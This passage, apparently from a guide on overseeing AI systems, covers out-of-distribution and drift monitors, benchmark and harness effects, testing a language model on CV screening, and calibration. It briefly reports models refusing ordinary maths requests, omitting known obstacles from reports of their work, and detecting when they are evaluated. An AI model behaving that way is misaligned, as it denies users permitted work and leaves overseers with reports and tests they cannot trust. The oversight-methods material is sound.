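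Of the three monitors, the failure monitor was the best at picking out errors. About 38% of the images it rejected were real errors, compared with about 22% for each of the other two, which is barely above the 20.2% among all images. Used alone, the failure monitor rejected only about one image in ten and left an error rate of 18.1% among accepted images. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other because their separate gains nearly add up, but this is weak evidence, since the gains from monitors that rejected images at random would add up in much the same way.

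The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. They applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths and left the navigation data unchanged, so the condition monitor could not have detected the damage. These are some of the results, again as percentages of all images.

| Corruption | Model wrong | Errors missed by familiarity monitor | Correct outputs it rejected | Errors missed by failure monitor |
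|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strong | 81.6 | 0 | 18.4 | 76.9 |
| Out-of-focus blur, medium | 42.1 | 0 | 57.9 | 32.7 |
| Fog, mild | 24.2 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 19.2 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 |

In strong noise, the failure monitor was nearly useless. The familiarity monitor missed nothing, but only because it rejected every image, as it also did with medium out-of-focus blur. It was detecting the noise and could not tell a good output from a bad one. In strong fog, it rejected about 95% of images although the model was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such conditions are rare, which seems fair if the pilot can land without the system. Both monitors missed frosted-glass blur, probably because it hardly changes the four numbers.

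### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

The fog results illustrate an objection that Guérin and colleagues had already made to familiarity monitors in general. An overseer wants to catch errors, and unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. To find out how good a proxy it is, they simulated a perfect familiarity monitor, which they could do because they had assembled the images themselves and knew which were familiar.

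The experiments used two neural networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed objects for which the network had no category, so it was bound to be wrong about them. Even on those sets, the perfect monitor usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images, which the monitor accepted. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, the monitor missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network classified correctly.

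The 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and it could be far worse in ordinary use. Suppose a program is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar one, and 1% of inputs are unfamiliar. Errors on familiar inputs then make up 4.95% of all cases and errors on unfamiliar inputs make up 1%, so a monitor that flagged every unfamiliar input and no familiar ones would miss 83% of the errors.

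There is also no clear line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Someone has to decide which of these steps counts as leaving the familiar range.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many popular detectors don't measure unfamiliarity. These detectors reuse a classifier trained for another purpose. Some flag an input when the classifier is unsure which label to choose. But the classifier can be unsure about a familiar photograph that shows two objects and confident about an unfamiliar one. Across 14 image models, detectors of this kind accepted on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

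Other detectors check whether the features a classifier extracts from an input are far from those of its training data. But a classifier learns only the features it needs for its training task. Li, Lu and colleagues trained one to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. That task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the classifier extracted similar features from both. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Larger models did better, but the problem remained.

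An alternative is to train a model to estimate how probable each input is. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) recounts a finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that such models can rate images from a different dataset as more probable than the images they were trained on. *CURE-OOD* (2026) reports a similar reversal for detectors tested on models that predict patients' survival from scans. After a change in scanner settings, the detectors sometimes rated familiar scans as less familiar than scans taken with the new settings.

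These two objections support different conclusions. If a detector measures the model's uncertainty, it is a poor test of whether an input is unfamiliar, but it may still be a decent test for errors, which are what the overseer wanted to catch. Dario and colleagues therefore class most such detectors as failure monitors and judge them by the errors they catch. I expect that many disagreements about whether a detector "works" are about whether it should detect unfamiliar inputs or errors.

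Knowing how an input is unfamiliar helps the overseer estimate the risk of failure. In a test of robots, *VLA-Scope* (2026) changed one aspect of the task at a time and ran each kind of change 200 times. The robot failed in 77.5% of runs after a change to the camera and in 27.5% after a change to the layout. The overseer can use these rates as a reference for similar inputs, though they don't show whether this particular run will fail. Watching the run helped more. A program that predicted failure from the robot's progress scored 0.69 after 10 steps and 0.85 after 60, on the same scale as before.

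### Limits in theory, and the case for layers

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a program given only familiar inputs is not guaranteed to learn the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar ones, even if the two never overlap. However many familiar examples the program has, infinitely many boundaries fit them, and it has seen no unfamiliar ones.

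If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from familiar ones, a program that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar one. It will wrongly reject some familiar inputs, but fewer as it gets more training examples. A holiday snapshot sent to a retinal program by mistake is probably far enough from every retinal photograph for this to work, but a slightly blurred retinal photograph is not, because slight blur barely changes the image.

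A detector's test score means little unless the overseer knows how much the out-of-scope test inputs differed from the in-scope ones. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a filter tested on 100 images. Half were brain MRI scans, and the rest were photographs, X-rays and non-medical images. The test included no brain CT scans and no MRI scans spoiled by movement or equipment faults, which seem more likely to be submitted by mistake in a hospital.

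The best reply to the objections is to use separate scores for the input's familiarity and the prediction's probable correctness, since no single score measures both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an output only if both scores pass their thresholds. They prove that the best pair of thresholds never does worse than the best single one. This is a weak guarantee, because one can always set the second threshold so low that everything passes. In practice, someone has to choose both thresholds before seeing the new inputs.

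They also tested this by choosing thresholds on one set of unfamiliar images and applying them to another. The correctness and familiarity scores together reached 26.0 on a 100-point measure (F1) that rewards accepting correct outputs and rejecting the rest. This was a small gain over the correctness score alone, which reached 24.4, and the familiarity score alone, which reached 24.9. Across their wider tests, the familiarity score helped noticeably with very different inputs and only marginally with similar ones, which fits the theory.

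Other recent work supports this. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs were worse at detecting errors. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review, found no clearly best detection method and favours using several in layers.

When checks are layered, one can also keep cases from reaching the next. In one of the robot tests, the program scored a run for risk of failure only if an earlier check had let it through. That check held back 216 of 1,400 runs on altered tasks, and 45 of those 216 failed without getting a risk score. A safer design would run both checks on every case.

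### What a person can check without tools

Some inputs are so clearly out of scope that anyone who looks will notice. According to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), photographs of the outside of the eye, and even chest X-rays, can end up in systems meant for retinal images. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which a radiology model was given an artificial X-ray containing an apple-shaped shadow. The model confidently labelled the apple a prosthesis, the nearest thing it had learned. A radiologist would almost certainly have noticed that something was odd, even without being able to explain the shadow.

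An overseer can check the input against each line of the scope statement. They can check, for example, that the photograph is in focus and shows the right part of the body, that the patient is an adult, that no fields are empty, and that the form looks the same as it did last week. Changes to a form are easy to overlook. If a laboratory switches its blood glucose reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, a reading of 126 becomes 7.0. A program built for the old unit would then classify a patient on the threshold of diabetes as having dangerously low blood sugar.

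Software can run many of these checks on every record. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists completeness, format, freshness and consistency among the properties that organisations monitor. But software can check only what the record contains. A nurse may know that a patient had eye surgery last year even though nobody entered it.

Looking at the input also has limits, because an input that looks fine to the overseer may still be one the model handles badly. Guérin and colleagues point out that the images that are hard for people are not always the ones that are hard for a model. In the runway experiment, even the mildest level of noise raised the model's error rate from 20% to 32%.

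Strict quality checks have drawbacks, as Google found when it tried its retinal screening program in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports observations from 11 clinics that used the program. It rejected photographs that were not clear enough to grade, which in the first six months meant 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Nurses often worked in rooms that they could not darken properly, and the developers had trained the program on better images. Under the original protocol, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. This frustrated nurses who could see that the eye looked healthy.

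The gate worked as intended, since those photographs were outside the program's scope, but patients whose photographs were refused then had to make the trip. The researchers changed the protocol so that a specialist would first look at the refused photograph together with the patient's records, and many patients could avoid the trip. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later reported results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The program caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease and correctly cleared 95.4% of the patients without it. The clinics still used the gate, since ungradable photographs remained one of the reasons for referral. Anyone planning a similar system should estimate how many cases the gate will refuse under local conditions and decide who will handle them.

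### One odd input, or slow drift across many

A system can also leave its scope gradually, without any single input looking strange. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because a camera lens gets dirty. In label drift, the mix of predictions changes, perhaps because more sick patients are coming in. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes.

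Engineers detect drift by comparing a recent batch of cases with a reference batch. Suppose a retinal program flagged 13.5% of patients during validation. A clinic that screens 500 patients a month should then expect about 68 flags, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.135 × 0.865), or about 7.6. Chance alone will rarely take the number below 45 or above 90. If the program flags 100 patients one month, something has probably changed. More disease, a dirty lens or a recent software update could each explain the increase, so a person has to investigate.

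Comparing each month with the previous one can miss a slow change. If the share of patients flagged rises by one percentage point a month, that is only five extra patients, and the comparison will almost never raise an alarm, even though the share nearly doubles in a year. A comparison with the original validation figures would probably catch the rise within about five months. Tracking more measures produces more false alarms. If the clinic tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per week, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in any given week, and staff may soon stop looking into them.

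Engineers monitor drift in place of accuracy because the correct answers often arrive late or never. This doesn't work for concept drift, where the correct output for the same input changes. If, under new guidelines, clinics should refer patients at an earlier stage of disease, more of the outputs can become wrong even though the photographs and the flags haven't changed. Only a comparison with correct answers will reveal this, which is a good reason to have a specialist grade a random sample of cases every month.

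Correct answers are also needed when a familiarity monitor adjusts itself. Some monitors update their threshold from recent inputs so that they don't keep rejecting cases after a harmless change. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that no method can always do this safely using only the unfamiliarity scores. When more inputs than usual get high scores, ordinary inputs may have drifted, in which case the monitor should relax its threshold, or a batch of bad inputs may have arrived while ordinary ones stayed the same, in which case it should not. The two situations can produce identical scores, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat them alike.

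The cost can be large. Let α be the share of ordinary inputs that the monitor may reject, and π the share of bad inputs in the batch. If the monitor has to respect α even when the cause is drift, then in the worst case it can catch at most

α ÷ [π + α(1 − π)]

of the bad inputs when the cause is a bad batch. With α at 5% and π at 10%, that is 34%. A person who opens a few dozen of the high-scoring cases may be able to tell at once which situation it is.

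It is hard to say how well drift monitoring works in practice. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed 78 sources that present an approach or tool for monitoring live systems. Of these, 45 contained no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live use.

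## What counts as validated scope for a general-purpose language model?

The scope statement for the retinal program had eight entries, and a nurse could check most of them by looking at the patient, the camera and the photograph. The scope of a general-purpose language model is harder to describe. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text, and it can answer questions, summarise, translate, write code or screen job applications, depending on its instructions (the prompt). Its developer usually cannot fill in the entries for task, population or setting, because customers choose them later.

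### Why the usual definition breaks down

A general-purpose language model can take any text as input. Mukundan and colleagues point out that writing down a probability distribution over all possible texts does not make real conversations follow it. What a user types next depends on the model's last reply, the interface and the task the user is trying to finish. A test average estimates performance on the population the test cases came from, and for an open-ended chat product it is unclear what that population should be.

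An overseer also can't measure how far an input lies from the training data, as chemists do, because the developers of the leading models keep most of that data secret. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied recruitment software that runs on another company's model in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They found that under the European Union's AI Act, the model's developer only has to give the software's maker high-level information about the model and its data. The detailed account of the training goes to regulators.

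Errors are also harder to define. A clinical summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" reads well and is mostly accurate, but it presents a suspicion as a fact. Williams and colleagues, cited by Mukundan and colleagues, checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. They found invented content in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, yet rated the average potential for harm as low. The error rate therefore depends on whether all such inventions and omissions count as errors, or only those likely to cause serious harm.

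Finally, the model can change while the product keeps its name. Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. One user found it "basically unusable" for mathematics at first because it refused requests, but good after an update. If this single anecdote is accurate, a test from the first days measured a system that customers could no longer get after the update.

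### What a benchmark score supports

Without a scope statement, overseers usually turn first to benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A high score shows that a model did well on those tasks under the test conditions, which is a sensible basis for choosing models to try. A very low score on a simple skill can rule a model out. But neither score shows how often the model will make errors in an organisation's own work.

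One reason is the mix of cases, as with the cats and dogs. According to *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economics working paper, a system performs worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

Many benchmarks also give credit for a success without showing whether the model would repeat it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests models on simple everyday questions, asked repeatedly and in several variants. The best models solved nearly every family of questions at least once, but none of the 18 models got through all the repeats and variants without an error, according to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026). An overseer who has seen a model do a task correctly once knows that it can do the task, but still doesn't know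 whether it will get it right the next time.

### The score belongs to the model and its setup

A model always runs inside other software, often called a harness, which sends it the input, controls how much of the earlier conversation it sees, and passes on its output. The harness can have a very large effect on how well the model performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, published these results, which Mowshowitz quotes.

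| Model | Adapted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.2% | 54.9% |

The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra's run cost about $4,100 with the adapted setup, compared with $24,200 with the standard one.

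OpenAI had described the mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official software then discarded a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

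OpenAI sells these models and had an interest in the higher figure, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to software built for the benchmark, but not to general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results, the standard one to compare models on equal terms and the adapted one to show how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

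For an overseer, the relevant setup is the one their own organization uses. If a company reads about the 100% result but connects the model through software that discards its reasoning, it may end up with something closer to the 70% system.

Smaller settings can also affect performance, and not always in the expected direction. Many models let the customer choose a reasoning effort, which limits how much the model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the standard setup, the previous version of Astra scored 62.7% at the highest effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with no reasoning. In the adapted setup, every effort level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Someone who had tested only the adapted setup would have concluded that the effort setting hardly mattered.

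Even the ranking of models can depend on the software they run in. *ShellBench* (2026) compares models on everyday office and household tasks in five software environments. Averaged over 11 models, scores were close in two of the environments, at 45.2% in OpenClaw and 42.9% in Claude Code. Individual models varied far more. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, one of Meta's models scored 56% in the Pi environment and 38.1% in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code.

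The user is also part of the setup. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their ordinary sources. Some of the models' users left out information the model needed, and some did not follow good advice. A score for the model alone would have been a poor predictor of what these users concluded.

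### System cards and usage policies

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document about its safety tests and known problems. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the card for OpenAI's November models. Much of the card concerns whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Those risks matter a great deal for society, but tests for them have little bearing on whether a summary of a contract is right.

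OpenAI reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. An overseer can infer that "task completed" deserves a check, but not how often it will be false. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra can detect when it is being evaluated. If a model behaves differently in a test, the results may not carry over to ordinary use. This could also happen in a customer's own test, which is a good reason to use real inputs in the real software, so that the test looks like ordinary work.

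A usage policy lists what the developer allows customers to do with a model. An overseer can treat a prohibition as a reason to stop. Permission is a much weaker reason to proceed because, like an entry in a scope statement, it does not show that anyone has tested that use. The conditions under which a model suits high-risk uses would be more informative, and Punzi and colleagues argue that developers should state them. Mukundan and colleagues add that any limit on use has to appear in the interface and in staff procedures, because a limit found only in technical documents may have little effect on what people do.

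### Uneven ability across similar tasks

These substitutes would be more useful if a model that did well on one task could be trusted on similar ones. The best-known evidence against this is a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. Gupta gives the main figures in *A Gold-Medal Mathematician That Can't Read a Clock*. On tasks within GPT-4's ability, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a task the researchers had designed to lie outside its ability, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The tasks looked similarly realistic, and the researchers called the boundary between them a "jagged technological frontier".

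GPT-4 is long out of date, but there is evidence that the unevenness has lasted. Gupta cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which reports that models good enough to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad read an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time. Humanity's First Exam still found errors on simple questions in late November 2026.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure the trend. They express a model's score on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and use the spread of these numbers as an index of unevenness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above human experts in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual reasoning, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and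 0.47 above on the same tasks, which lowers the index to 0.91. But the example uses only two tasks, and Morris and colleagues offer it as an illustration of the method.

Models' weaknesses also change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% even in the standard setup. But staff at Every, a company with early access to new models, tried GPT-6.2 Astra on their own work and found it a step back for writing. This was one team's impression, and other users were delighted with the model's mathematics. Overall, the evidence suggests that models have remained uneven while individual weaknesses have come and gone, so a list of things "AI can't do" is soon out of date.

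*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers an explanation for why failures keep surprising people. The tasks a model gets right are like the supports of a bridge, and longer spans between them are riskier. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the 8-metre spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If anything over 6 metres is unsafe, the published 5-metre average makes an unsafe crossing look safe.

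Gans then treats the supports as random points along a line of tasks. For a task x between two supports a and b, the uncertainty of the model's answer (its variance) is

(x − a)(b − x) ÷ (b − a),

which is zero at either support and greatest halfway between them. A random task lands, on average, in a gap twice as wide as the average gap. Doubling the number of supports halves the uncertainty but leaves this ratio unchanged. Larger models would then fail less often without their failures becoming any easier to foresee.

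This theoretical model may be too pessimistic in assuming that supports are placed at random, because developers can work on the gaps their customers complain about. Its practical advice is sounder. A walker who can see the supports can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Gans also shows that learning the whole map is slow when tasks differ in many ways, so an organisation does better to test the few tasks it needs.

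A validation test should also vary the difficulty of its tasks. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists earlier findings that accuracy can collapse abruptly beyond some level of complexity, and that more reasoning can reduce accuracy. So good results on five-page contracts are weak evidence of how well a model will handle fifty-page ones.

### Testing the model on local cases

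Suppose an employer wants a general-purpose model to help screen applications for jobs as payroll clerks. According to Punzi and colleagues, screening software usually extracts information from each CV, converts it into a form that can be compared with the job description, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. Together with a bank, they drew up 488 questions that a maker of such software should be able to answer, including which languages it supports and whether the test data represent its real use. They have not yet evaluated the questions in live recruitment. The test below is invented, but it addresses the same concerns.

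The employer first chooses a question with a correct answer that the output can be compared with, such as "Does this CV show at least two years of payroll work?" An instruction like "Rate this applicant's suitability from 0 to 100" is unsuitable because it has no such answer. The employer also keeps the prompt, the model version, the settings and the program that turns CVs into text unchanged, since changing any of them could affect the results.

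Next, the employer draws 200 CVs at random from all the applications it received last year for such jobs, including those it rejected, because the model has to work on every applicant. Recruiters then pick another 50 hard cases, such as part-time work, foreign job titles and CVs in a second language. The employer reports these separately, because including them would make the average error rate look worse than it is. Whoever writes the prompt should see neither set, or they may tune it to those CVs.

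Before looking at any output, the employer defines an error as a "yes" for someone without the experience or a "no" for someone with it. The employer also has to decide how to count an answer of "unclear".

Two recruiters then read every CV and answer the question themselves, without seeing the model's answer, because a grader who has already read a fluent answer may go along with it. A third recruiter settles disagreements. Comparing the two recruiters' answers also tests whether the question is clear. If they disagree about 20 of the 200 CVs, the rule for counting part-time work probably needs rewriting before anyone judges the model.

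Suppose the model makes 6 errors in 200 cases, a rate of 3%. Another 200 CVs would probably give a slightly different number, so the employer should report a range. With e for the observed error rate and n for the number of cases, a standard formula for the 95% interval, due to Wilson, is

[e + z²/2n ± z√(e(1 − e)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For 6 errors in 200, the formula gives an error rate of 1.4% to 6.4%. (Even with no errors in 200, the 3/n rule would only have supported a rate below 1.5%.) The employer applies the same formula to each subgroup.

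| Group | CVs | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Ordinary text files | 160 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.3% to 4.4% |
| Scans and unusual layouts | 40 | 4 | 10.0% | 4.0% to 23.1% |
| Applicants with the experience | 50 | 5 | 10.0% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| Applicants without it | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.1% to 3.7% |

The model missed one in ten of the applicants who had the experience the employer is looking for, even though the average looks good. It also did badly on scans. If the layout made no difference, four or more of the six errors would fall among those 40 CVs by chance only about 1.5% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence if the employer planned the comparison in advance, but much weaker if it searched a dozen subgroups for the worst one.

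The employer should also run each CV several times, because the same input can produce different answers. The repeats show how unstable the answers are, but they hardly narrow the interval because they add no new CVs.

Two useful checks among Punzi and colleagues' examples of evidence need no grading. The employer can remove a detail from the CVs or vary the applicants' profiles, then see whether the results change. An applicant's name has no bearing on their payroll experience, so if 3 of the 200 answers differ between two identical runs and 11 differ after the employer swaps the names, the names are probably affecting the answers.

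After any change to the model, prompt or software, the employer repeats the test, starting with the same 200 CVs. Suppose a new version makes 14 errors instead of 6. The interval for 14 is 4.2% to 11.4%, which overlaps with the old one, so the intervals alone don't settle whether the new version is worse. Comparing the results for each CV is more informative. If the new version corrected one old error and made nine new ones, nine of the ten changes were for the worse, and chance would produce a split that bad only about 1% of the time. The employer should also add a few new CVs each time, because staff who keep adjusting the prompt will gradually fit it to the old ones.

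This procedure depends on the employer knowing when the model has changed. If the developer offers fixed, dated versions, the employer can choose one. Otherwise, the employer can rerun a small set of CVs every week and check whether the answers change.

The employer can now write a scope statement much like the retinal program's. It might cover one question about payroll experience, applicants for clerk jobs, CVs in English as ordinary text files, and one combination of model version, prompt and software. Scanned CVs would stay out of scope until the employer found a better way to convert them. Mukundan and colleagues also want any approval to name the role that the output may play in the decision. The test supports using the model to find payroll experience in a CV, but not to predict who would be a good clerk.

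## How much does the system's stated confidence tell the overseer?

The employer that tested a language model on payroll CVs knows that the model is wrong on about 3% of them, but not which ones. A confidence figure next to each answer could help. If the six wrong answers out of 200 all had a confidence of 60% and the rest had 99%, a recruiter could check only those six CVs. Real confidence figures are rarely that useful, and they can fall short in two ways.

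### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies, so that about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are right. It discriminates if its confidence is higher on right outputs than on wrong ones. Each of the four invented programs in this table gets 80 of 100 outputs right.

| Program | Stated confidence | Right outputs | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
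|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 | Yes | No |
| B | 99% on 80, 95% on 20 | 80 of the 80, none of the 20 | No | Perfectly |
| C | 98% on 50, 62% on 50 | 49 and 31 | Yes | Partly |
| D | 99% on all 100 | 80 | No | No |

Program A's stated confidence is accurate but doesn't help an overseer choose which outputs to check. Program B seems far too confident because its stated confidence never drops below 95%, but an overseer who knew the pattern in its confidence scores could find every error by checking 20 outputs.

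The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Programs A and D score 0.5, B scores 1 and C scores 0.78.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough graded outputs, an engineer can replace each stated figure with the share of outputs given that figure that were right. This would turn B's "95%" into 0%. No similar replacement can help A, because all its outputs have the same figure. An overseer choosing between systems should therefore probably ask about discrimination first.

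The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort N outputs into bands by confidence. For each band b, with n_b outputs, they take the gap between the share that were right and the average confidence. They then average the gaps, weighted by the size of each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose a program's 500 test outputs fall into three bands.

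| Band | Outputs | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70% to 90% | 150 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% to 100% | 250 | 96% | 88% | 8 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 percentage points. The last row matters more to the overseer than the total, because people are most likely to skip checking those outputs. The program's confidence in that band implies an error rate of 4%, but 12% of the outputs were wrong. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, though it could easily explain the one in the first band, where the share of correct outputs would vary by about 5 points from one sample of 100 to the next.

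A low ECE can also mislead. Program A, for example, has an ECE of zero. Because the ECE averages within each confidence band, overconfidence on scanned CVs can also cancel out underconfidence on ordinary ones in the same band.

### Where the figure comes from

A program that sorts inputs into categories usually computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Engineers often correct these probabilities by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, the "temperature", which they choose using graded cases. For example, if "disease" leads "no disease" by 3 points, the program's confidence is 95%. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 82%. With two categories, this doesn't change how the outputs rank by confidence, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

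A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a one-word answer such as "yes", this probability works much as it does in a classifier. For a longer answer, the combined probability is that of the exact wording, and the model could have put the same fact in many other ways. For example, a sentence of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 98%, has a probability of only 45%.

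Many developers don't let customers see token probabilities, so users ask the model how sure it is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests of small language models that, when asked for a percentage, gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities, though still too high. The two findings are compatible because the first is about how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the second is about how closely it matches the model's actual accuracy.

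Miao and Ungar, whom *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also cites, found some evidence about the cause by examining the numbers that models compute internally. One pattern tracked calibration and another tracked stated confidence, and the two were geometrically unrelated. A model can therefore contain usable information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

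A third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. The difficulty is that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are three strings of text but one answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by grouping answers that imply each other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

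−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Measuring semantic entropy across repeated runs detects answers that the model makes up afresh each time, but not an error that it repeats. If the model always counts a bookkeeping job as payroll work, ten runs will produce the same wrong answer, and the semantic entropy will be zero. Repeated runs also multiply the computation needed, so researchers have tried training models to state in a single answer how much repeated answers would probably agree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The preregistered method failed, and a version devised after the results were known worked, so the success needs a fresh test.

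### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns confidence figures of any quality into a set of possible answers, with a mathematical guarantee of how often the set will contain the correct one. Suppose a program assigns probabilities to the five grades of diabetic retinopathy, and the clinic wants the set to contain the correct grade 90% of the time. The permitted error rate, α, is then 10%.

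1. The clinic collects n graded photographs that played no part in training, say 499.
2. For each photograph, it calculates a score: 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct grade. High scores mean that the program did badly.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 450th. Suppose this score is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the set includes every grade whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every grade with a probability of at least 15%.

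If the program gives a patient a 5% chance of no disease, 50% of mild, 35% of moderate, 8% of severe and 2% of the most advanced grade, the set is "mild or moderate".

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. This is because, if the new patient comes from the same source as the 499, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 450. This holds even if the program is uncalibrated or bad, although a bad program produces large sets.

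The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could be shuffled without changing the probabilities. It holds on average over such cases and over the possible choices of the 499 photographs. For a particular set of 499, the long-run coverage will usually be between 87% and 93%.

The 90% guarantee is an average across all sets, so it does not give this patient's set a 90% chance of being right. Suppose half of the sets contain all five grades, and so are always right, while the other half contain a single grade and are right 80% of the time. Coverage is 90% overall, but one in five of the single-grade sets is wrong, and those are the sets the overseer will be most tempted to act on.

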